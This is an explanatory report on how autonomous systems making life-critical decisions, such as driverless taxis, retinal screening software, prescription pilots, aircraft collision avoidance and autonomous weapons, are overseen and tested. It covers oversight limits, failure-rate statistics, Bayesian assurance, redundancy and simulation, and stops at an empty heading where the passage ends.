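# Testing and governing autonomous AI that makes life-critical decisions with limited human oversight

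## What a life-critical decision is, and what human oversight can mean

A life-critical decision is one that, if wrong, can directly cause death or serious injury. Surgeons, pilots, drivers and soldiers make such decisions, and machines now make some of them too. Software steers taxis through city traffic with nobody at the wheel, examines photographs of the retina for signs of a disease that can cause blindness, and picks out incoming missiles for a ship's guns to shoot down. Engineers wrote the rules for some of this software by hand, but a growing share of it uses machine learning, in which developers train a program on many examples instead of writing out its rules.

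The traditional safeguard against a machine's mistakes is a person who catches them. In the strict sense, an autonomous system chooses and carries out an action without a person approving that action. Looser definitions are common. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses one that includes any system able to act "with little or no human supervision", and "little" can cover a wide range of supervision. The strict definition depends only on whether somebody approved the action before it took effect.

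### Where the person stands

A person *in the loop* approves each action, while a person *on the loop* watches and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* when no one can intervene in time. A supervisor with a live video feed and a stop button is still out of the loop if the harm is complete before they can press the button.

The position can also differ between decisions made by the same machine. A driverless car can brake for a child with no human involvement and, a minute later, wait at a closed road for human advice.

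### Four cases

The driverless taxi is the most familiar example. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Remote assistance staff advise a driverless vehicle from a distance but do not continuously drive it. At Waymo they do not continuously monitor the cars either. They answer when a car sends a request, and the driving software can reject the answer. Some of them could prompt a stopped car to creep out of its lane at 2 miles per hour, but none had more direct control than that, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A remote worker can therefore help when a street is blocked, using whatever pictures and data the car transmits, but cannot intervene when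 a cyclist swerves in front of it. Remote help can also cause harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven driverless-vehicle companies from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from a remote worker and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. A clinic uploads photographs of the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* described it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without also needing a clinician's interpretation. Clinic staff have time to intervene but may not be trained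 to read retinal images. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go a year without another check.

Prescription software is moving toward a similar position in stages. In Utah, the company Doctronic is piloting an AI system that questions patients and recommends whether to renew their existing prescriptions. The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a first phase in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. That rule still applied in October 2026, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so Doctronic's system is not yet autonomous by the strict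 definition. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

A newer Utah pilot reduces physician review in stages. Nolla Health's app selects and prescribes acne treatments from photographs of the face. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, once a week. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month. Acne creams are hardly life-critical, but the same schedule could be used for a riskier drug. A physician who reads a prescription a week later can correct the next one but cannot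 stop the patient from using the first.

In the aircraft case, the human acts first and the machine is the backup. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is about to become unavoidable, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it and has the best view of anyone, but may be disoriented or have blacked out under high acceleration, and nobody on the ground could act soon enough.

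Automatic intervention can also cause a crash. MCAS, a function on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) classes the accidents involving MCAS as failures that arise at least partly from interactions between components. Checking each component against its own requirements can miss such failures.

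The last case is a weapon that selects its own target. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear how wide a "group" may be, so the line between the two categories is not sharp. The definitions may also change, because a presidential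 memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days to the directive that contains them, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reported.

The operator at the console of a ship's defensive gun is the person who could intervene. The operator has seconds to do so, and knows little beyond what the sensors and the weapon's own software display.

### Three ways oversight runs short

The plainest limit on human oversight is time. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and its American support centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres a second. If the reply takes as long as the request, the car travels about 4 metres while communicating with an American centre and nearly 7 with one abroad, not counting the time the person spends looking at the scene. More staff or better training would not remove this delay.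 The same limit applies when a missile is seconds from a ship or a jet is in a dive.

Sometimes a person has enough time to review any one decision but not all of them. Waymo's figures imply one remote worker on duty for every 43 vehicles in its fleet. That may be enough if the cars rarely need advice, but outsiders cannot tell. All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their staff step in. In the last phase of Nolla's pilot, doctors may never read nine out of ten prescriptions. More staff would help in such cases, but saving staff time is much of the reason for automating. Utah officials, for example, list a lighter workload for clinicians as a possible benefit of the Doctronic pilot.

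Military planners have had to account for attacks that come too fast for a crew to handle, or too many at a time. An older version of the Department of Defense directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets, though not people, in local defence against these "time-critical or saturation attacks".

A reviewer with enough time may still lack the skill or information to judge a case. Part of IDx-DR's appeal is that its users don't need specialist skill. According to the University of Iowa Research Park (2018) announcement, it is usable by health workers "who may not normally be involved in eye care". Specialists can lack information too. The doctors who reviewed Doctronic's renewals judged them on the information the AI had gathered, according to Fierce Healthcare. If the software fails to ask about a symptom, the doctor checking its recommendation may not hear of it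 either, and on that point she is no more independent of the software than a clinic assistant using IDx-DR is, despite her expertise.

These limits matter even where rules put a person in charge. People also tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of it. The column calls the person in such a post a "moral crumple zone", a phrase from the academic Madeleine Clare Elish, because that person takes the blame for a failure of the whole system much as the front of a car takes the force of a collision.

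### Conditions of use, and what happens outside them

If nobody can catch an AI system's errors, it is important to limit the system to work it can do. Its operational design domain is the stated conditions (places, weather, patients, tasks) in which its makers intend it to work. Doctronic's domain covers renewals of listed drugs and excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes of treatment. A self-driving taxi's domain might be certain streets in certain weather.

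The conditions an AI system meets in use can differ from those in which engineers trained or tested it, a difference they call distribution shift. For example, a clinic may buy a different camera, or snow may fall in a city where the developers collected data only on dry roads. Hodge and colleagues add that the usual accuracy figures, which developers calculate on a fixed set of data, can hide failures in some of the conditions the system is meant to handle and are a poor guide to how it will cope with inputs unlike those it has seen.

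A well-designed system therefore has a fallback, a safer state or action for when it cannot continue. A driverless taxi pulls over, retinal screening software gives no result on a poor photograph, and prescription software refers the patient to a doctor. Under the older text of the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets by itself if it loses communications.

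Some fallbacks are much safer than others. Several driverless-vehicle companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars will seek a "minimal risk condition", typically the side of the road, when they cannot reach a remote worker in time. The office objected that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without the help it failed to get. A diving jet cannot stop, so the pull-up is itself the fallback. For a ship under attack, holding fire may be the most dangerous choice. Every fallback also depends on the system detecting that it is in trouble, which it may not do under distribution shift.

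### Why learned software is harder to inspect

Safety engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it is safe and fit for its real use. A car that stops flawlessly for every object on its specified list would pass verification, but it would fail validation if someone had left school buses off the list. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot be because it rests on assumptions about the environment. They regard identifying those assumptions as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the job. Hodge and colleagues describe a related division in the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448, where verification concentrates on hazardous situations that engineers already know about and validation on those they do not.

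Conventional safety software suits this scheme fairly well. A reviewer can read the rule by which a collision-avoidance system compares a flight path with a terrain map, and check whether the code follows it. Learned software is harder to verify because there is no complete specification to check it against. Developers train it on examples because nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, outfit and light.

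The internals of machine-learning systems are also opaque. Classical assurance aims to show that dangerous failures will stay below a stated rate, and it relies on a near-complete understanding of how a critical component works. Bloomfield and Rushby think this understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with simpler components. Others try to make the learned part itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and restriction, and Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches when done well. The two are hard to separate in a self-driving car, because a guard that watches for other vehicles may itself need machine learning to detect them.

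Reviewing physicians thought Doctronic's system was overly cautious in passing some cases to a doctor, and a co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be an improvement, but the published results describe the software before any such tuning, and someone has to show that they still hold afterwards.

### What changes when nobody catches the errors

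If software makes a dangerous error in a fraction *e* of cases, and a human reviewer misses a fraction *m* of those errors, then dangerous errors get past the reviewer in a fraction *e* × *m* of cases. For example, if the software errs once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, one case in 10,000 goes wrong. Removing the reviewer would raise that rate tenfold, even with the same software.

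A good record under supervision can therefore mislead. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a practitioner had to authorise every renewal during that period, so the record reflects the combined performance of the software and the practitioners. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

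Counting how often the doctor disagrees comes closer to measuring *e*, and Utah uses such counts to decide when to allow less supervision. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to advance a phase, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and miss none of the "hard stops" that should send an unsuitable patient to a doctor. That standard is sensible for acne cream, but it would still allow five disagreements in a hundred prescriptions, and an error shared by the software and the physician would count as agreement.

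Developers and regulators can use other evidence in place of a human reviewer: long test runs without a failure, simulated emergencies, mathematical proofs, clinical trials, crash records, and the findings of accident investigators. Each must be examined equally closely for what it can establish about the machine once a person no longer catches its errors.

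## How much testing a low failure rate would take

The most direct evidence that a machine can work without a human checker is a long run in which it does so and nobody gets hurt. How much a clean run proves depends on its length and on the failure rate being tested, meaning the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, mile or case. Demonstrating the low rates that people expect of cars and aircraft takes a very long run, and researchers have spent decades looking for ways to shorten it.

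### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each unit of exposure (a mile, an hour or a patient), independently of the other units. The chance of getting through one unit without a failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* units without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A dangerous system could still have a clean run by luck. Testers therefore look for the value of *p* at which luck would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

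(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles a number of test cases without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by that number. For example, if retinal screening software examines 3,000 patients who have the disease and misses none, its developers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. To support a given target rate, a test with no failures therefore needs about three divided by that rate in cases.

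If a failure occurs during the test, the test has to run longer. The chance of at most one failure in *n* units is about e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*), which drops to 5% when *np* reaches 4.74, compared with 3 for a test with no failures.

"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test this long would produce no failures at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean a 95% probability that the system is safe enough. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the system seemed to be safe enough before the test.

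### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

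A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Fleets have since grown, and at the same pace Waymo's 3,000 vehicles would need about five months, though real taxis would take longer because they stop to charge and wait for passengers. But a company can only run a fleet that size by putting it into service, and Kalra and Paddock asked whether test drives could establish safety before that.

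Other claims take much longer to establish than parity. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester needs to count about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20% safer than people, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing it, and an 80% chance would take 11 billion. An 80% chance of showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

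| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

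*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the billion-mile figures from RAND and two companies because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This problem barely affects the 5-billion-mile figure, since a fleet 20% safer than humans would still cause about 43 deaths over that distance. It matters more for large improvements. For a fleet 62% safer than humans, the RAND formula gives only 243 million miles, over which the fleet would cause about one death. But with one death, the exact calculation requires 435 million miles just to show that the fleet is at least as safe as humans, so the approximation understates the testing needed in this case.

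The human benchmark also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles, so a fleet could match the older rate but not the newer one. Whether matching the average driver is good enough is a separate question.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much harder target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and notes that this formally excluded software faults. Even at that rate, the paper points out, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

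By the zero-failure formula, showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours on average takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That would take a single unit about 340,000 years, or 1,000 units running at once about 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and a group of 10,000 units would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

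Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and can be tested quickly. Flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, so a billion hours of flying contains an enormous number of them. Software that handles one input a day could meet the same target after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. This is partly why accelerated testing in simulation is appealing. But a person or another program must also check whether each answer was right, which may take much longer than running the test.

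Because developers fix bugs as they test, Butler and Finelli also estimated how long testing would take if the software kept improving. They used published data on six programs, in one of which the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 after developers removed six bugs. Even if the trend continued all the way to the target, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

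Frequent faults show up early in testing, so the ones that remain are rare. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

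Statistical testing is still useful. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends it for software at the most demanding safety level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that every unit of exposure carries the same risk, but a change of weather is enough to make that false. A car might cause one death per 100 million miles on dry roads and ten on wet ones. Its overall rate would be 1.45 deaths per 100 million miles in a city where 5% of driving is in the rain, and 3.7 in a city where 30% is, even though the car and the list of permitted conditions are the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After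 Context Changes*, therefore define a vehicle's operating conditions by both which situations can occur and how often each one does.

The trials also need to be independent, which a thousand trips down the same street are not. If each situation in a test log appears in ten near-identical copies, the log holds only about a tenth as much evidence as the same number of independent trials, and the true bound on the failure rate is about ten times looser. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car's planned movement go ahead. Each decision resembles the next so closely that they call independence "only approximate, at best". In the calculations in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), consecutive failures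 require more additional testing than the same number spread out.

Failures are also hard to count. During test drives, a trained operator takes over when a crash looks likely, and engineers then have to work out what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. A safety monitor creates the same difficulty, because a safe outcome after it brakes does not show that braking was necessary. The log may also record that the monitor was wrong without recording whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake, two errors with very different risks. Salako and Muhammad found that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

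Finally, the formula applies only if the system stays the same throughout the test, but driverless-car companies update their software while they test. If they updated it monthly and each update reset the count to zero, Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would never reach 275 million miles, because they would cover less than 2 million in a month.

### Starting from prior confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything engineers knew before the test, but Bayesian inference uses that knowledge. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the "prior", and the assessor revises them using the test results.

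Littlewood and Strigini showed that an assessor who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. To be 50% sure that it will run for a billion more hours without failure, the assessor would first have to see it do so for a billion hours. If an assessor is highly confident after a short test, that confidence must come mostly from what they believed before the test.

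Hardly anyone can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate of a new car. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the cars meet our engineering target." The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

If the test produces no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. The 90% sits exactly at the engineering target, and the other 10% sits just above the highest acceptable rate, where a test has the most trouble telling a bad system from a good one. Call the prior confidence *θ*, the target *ε* and the highest acceptable rate *p*. Applying Bayes' rule and requiring a final confidence of 95% gives

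*n* ≈ ln[19 × (1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate as *p* and a rate 100 times lower as *ε*. With 90% prior confidence, the fleet needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With 10% it needs 476 million. The formula gives about 273 million for an assessor who starts at 50%, so the classical figure is close to what someone with an open mind would demand. Someone who is 95% confident at the outset needs no test at all.

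*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) optimistically suggests that relatively high prior confidence could make the testing feasible. It clearly can for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a farm or factory vehicle that must fail less than once in 1,000 miles would need fewer than 1,000 test miles without a failure, given 90% confidence that it is ten times better than required.

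However, if one death occurs, the same theorem raises the confident assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, well above the classical 435 million. Under the worst-case prior, the assessor's 90% confidence is now a belief that the cars are almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible with such cars, so it counts heavily against that belief.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the source of the 90%. A record of success with similar systems is one possible source, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record gives only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. In the driverless-car example, a success is a fleet that kills fewer than one person per 9 billion miles,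 and showing that for even one fleet by driving alone would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The subsystem could justify that confidence as long as it does not depend on machine learning to detect what is in front of the car.

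Another option is to deploy only as widely as the evidence so far supports, rather than prove safety in advance. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys its cars in stages and uses their safe operation so far to support a prediction about the next stage only. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an assessor with no prior knowledge, after 19 million miles without a failure, the chance of another million without one is 95%. The company can expand its fleet as its safety record grows, but the public bears the risk while that record is still short.

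### How much evidence survives an update

A software update usually fixes something, but Littlewood and Strigini warned against carrying the old record over in full because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. Discarding the whole record seems wasteful, though, when engineers have changed one component and have good reason to think it improved.

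Zhao and colleagues worked out an intermediate answer. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show parity with human drivers given 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million.

The last figure is odd because it is more than the old version needed. The old version started with 90% confidence that it met a very strict target. The new one has only an 80% chance of being no worse than the old, and for the other 20% the method assumes the worst case, that the new version is just over the acceptable limit. A longer record for the old version can even make the problem worse. After an enormous number of clean miles, the old version may have been close to perfect, and its record is then weak evidence about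 a new version that might not be.

A change of surroundings raises the same problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues considered a car that has driven through one winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter traffic scenarios without a failure could provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. The benefit levelled off as winter data accumulated, so a summer test would still have been needed. They left software updates to future work. Updates may well be harder to assess, because weather records can show that summer has fewer wet roads, but there is no comparably simple way to tell how retraining has changed a neural network.

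### Learning from near misses

Since deaths are rare, developers could track more common events that tend to precede them, such as injuries, minor crashes and near misses. For human drivers in 2013, there were about 71 reported injuries for every death, and a fleet can show that it matches the human injury rate in under 4 million miles of driving. Bloomfield and Rushby propose near-miss detection as an early warning for systems too important to be allowed to fail.

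A sudden rise in near misses is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a low number is weaker evidence of safety. Inferring few deaths from few near misses requires knowing the ratio between them, and the ratio for humans may not hold for software. A driverless car might avoid nearly all the parking scrapes and rear-end collisions that people cause, yet fail badly in some rare situation that a person would handle without thinking. Its injury record would look excellent until that situation came up.

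Another weakness of disengagements, when a test driver takes control from the car, is that their number depends on how cautious the drivers are as well as how good the car is. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. In their 2020 paper, they recommended forecasts from such models for planning but argued against basing safety decisions on them.

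### Why redundant channels do not multiply

Engineers have long built reliable hardware from unreliable parts by installing spares. If two pumps each fail on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. If software worked this way, developers could largely avoid the testing problem by measuring two moderate failure rates and multiplying them to get a tiny one.

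Butler and Finelli show how much a reliability estimate can depend on assuming that versions of a program fail independently. In their example, three teams write separate versions, and the system follows the majority. Each version fails once in a million executions. The majority is wrong only if at least two versions fail together. There are three possible pairs, so if failures are independent, the system's failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or three failures in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about one failure in 100 hours.

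Having separate teams write the versions does not make their failures independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that no version ever fails on 99% of inputs, but each has a one-in-ten chance of failing on the remaining 1%. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But both fail on one in 100 of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs. That is 100 times the rate independence would give, even though neither team copied the other's mistakes.

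Experiments have found the same pattern. In the best-known one, by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Perception systems in cars are vulnerable to the same problem, since two neural networks trained on similar footage may both miss a pedestrian in an unusual posture. A doctor and the diagnostic software she checks may also both miss a faint lesion that is hard for either to detect.

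*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that redundant, diverse versions of a program can be expected to deliver some gain in reliability over a single version. But to quantify the gain, a tester has to know how often the versions fail together, and measuring that directly takes as long as testing the whole system as a single unit.

Testers also cannot assume that versions fail independently just because testing has found no joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of continuous testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

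## Simulation and scenario tests

Dangerous situations are rare on the road, so developers create them in simulators. A simulated car can meet the same jaywalking pedestrian 10,000 times, at slightly different speeds and in different light, without anyone getting hurt. The tests take days or weeks instead of centuries. But the results are evidence about the real car only if the simulated world behaves enough like the real one and the developers have thought of the situations that matter.

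### Building a scenario

A scenario test consists of a situation, values for its parameters, a simulator or track to run it on, and a rule for passing. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe how their employer, Waymo, builds such tests for emergencies caused by another road user.

The situation in a scenario test can come from a crash report, a recorded drive or an engineer's imagination. In one of Waymo's, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck into the car's path. Safety engineers call a description like this a functional scenario. Adding a range for each parameter, such as a car speed of 15 to 30 miles per hour, makes it a logical scenario. Choosing a single value for each parameter makes it a concrete scenario, which a computer can run.

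The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations, so Waymo picks representative ones. It ran more than 13,000 of them before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, about half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists.

Because some collisions are unavoidable, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the hazard, rather than requiring it never to crash. The model driver tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo uses the best outcome. The scenarios fall into 35 groups, and in each group the software must do at least as well as the model driver on both collisions and serious injuries. Good results with cars therefore can't offset bad results with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met this standard.

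The benchmark is demanding in one way, because the model driver always watches the road and no real driver does. But Waymo concentrates on scenarios that the model driver sometimes fails, because easy ones don't distinguish good driving from bad. Software can also fail where an attentive person never would, and Waymo relies on other tests to find those failures. The method leaves out broken sensors and any collision with a third vehicle after the car stops suddenly or swerves into another lane.

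### From recordings to real roads

Engineers can run a scenario in several ways, which differ in how much of the test is real.

| Test | What is real | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The driving software and recorded sensor data | What would follow if the software acted differently from the car that made the recording |
| Closed-loop simulation | The driving software | Errors in the models of sensors, brakes, tyres and other people |
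| Track test | The whole car | Situations too dangerous or elaborate to stage |
| Supervised road test | The whole car, in ordinary traffic | What would have happened if the test driver had not taken over |

An open-loop test runs driving software on a recording. If the software brakes half a second earlier than the recorded car did, the next images still show the view from the recorded car's position. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the images the software receives next. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, that the two methods can differ on which inputs cause failures.

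Many tests combine real driving with simulation. Waymo often records sensor data on a track, where drivers can stage an encounter at a safe distance. It then moves the other vehicles in simulation until the encounter becomes an emergency. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, other testers drive a real car on an empty track while feeding its computer a virtual street. In mixed reality, they add virtual obstacles to the real camera image.

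### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Plain random simulation wastes most runs on uneventful driving. An adversarial search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. For example, if moving a pedestrian half a metre brought the car closer to a collision, the search moves the pedestrian further in the next run. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two failure-finding methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found rare failures in simulation where plain random testing found none. A statistical analysis then identified a pattern of sensor noise common to the failures, which gives engineers something specific to investigate.

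Finding a failure shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it will. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, the search for individual failures, from estimating the probability of failure, and notes that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the conditions that lead to failure.

Importance sampling can produce an estimate of how often rare collisions happen. Suppose that a cyclist runs a red light in front of the car on one trip in 100,000, and that the car hits the cyclist in 2% of those cases. The rate is then one such collision per 5 million trips. Engineers who simulate 100,000 ordinary trips should expect to see about one such cyclist and probably no collision.

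Suppose testers make cyclists run red lights 1,000 times more often in simulation than in reality, so that it happens on one trip in 100. In 100,000 simulated trips, the car meets about 1,000 of these cyclists and hits about 20. Each collision counts as 1/1,000 of a collision, because the situation was 1,000 times too common. The weighted total is 0.02 collisions in 100,000 trips, or one in 5 million trips, which is the true rate. Seeing 20 collisions by plain sampling would take about 100 million trips.

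If a situation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) in the altered simulation, a failure in that situation gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

The method works only if the altered simulation can still produce every kind of failure, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally. A kind of failure that remains possible can still distort the estimate if the alteration makes it too rare. Suppose that, while adding cyclists, the engineers accidentally make fallen ladders 100 times rarer than on real roads. A single collision with a ladder would then count as 100 collisions, the same as 100,000 collisions with cyclists. Most test campaigns would include no ladder collisions and would report too low a collision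 rate. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns of both unstable weights and overlooked types of failure.

A thousandfold saving is also unusual, because engineers rarely know in advance which situation to make more common. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied an adaptive version of importance sampling to a complete driving system on a simulated highway and found it 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

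Their estimate depends on an assumed model of normal traffic, and the weights cannot correct errors in that model. In the cyclist example, if cyclists actually run the light on one trip in 10,000, the correct weight is 1/100 and the real rate is one collision per 500,000 trips, ten times the estimate. If the simulator also shows cyclists more clearly than real cameras do, and the real car would hit 6% of those who run the light, the real rate is 30 times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the engineers more confident in the estimate without correcting either error.

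### Comparing simulated and real results

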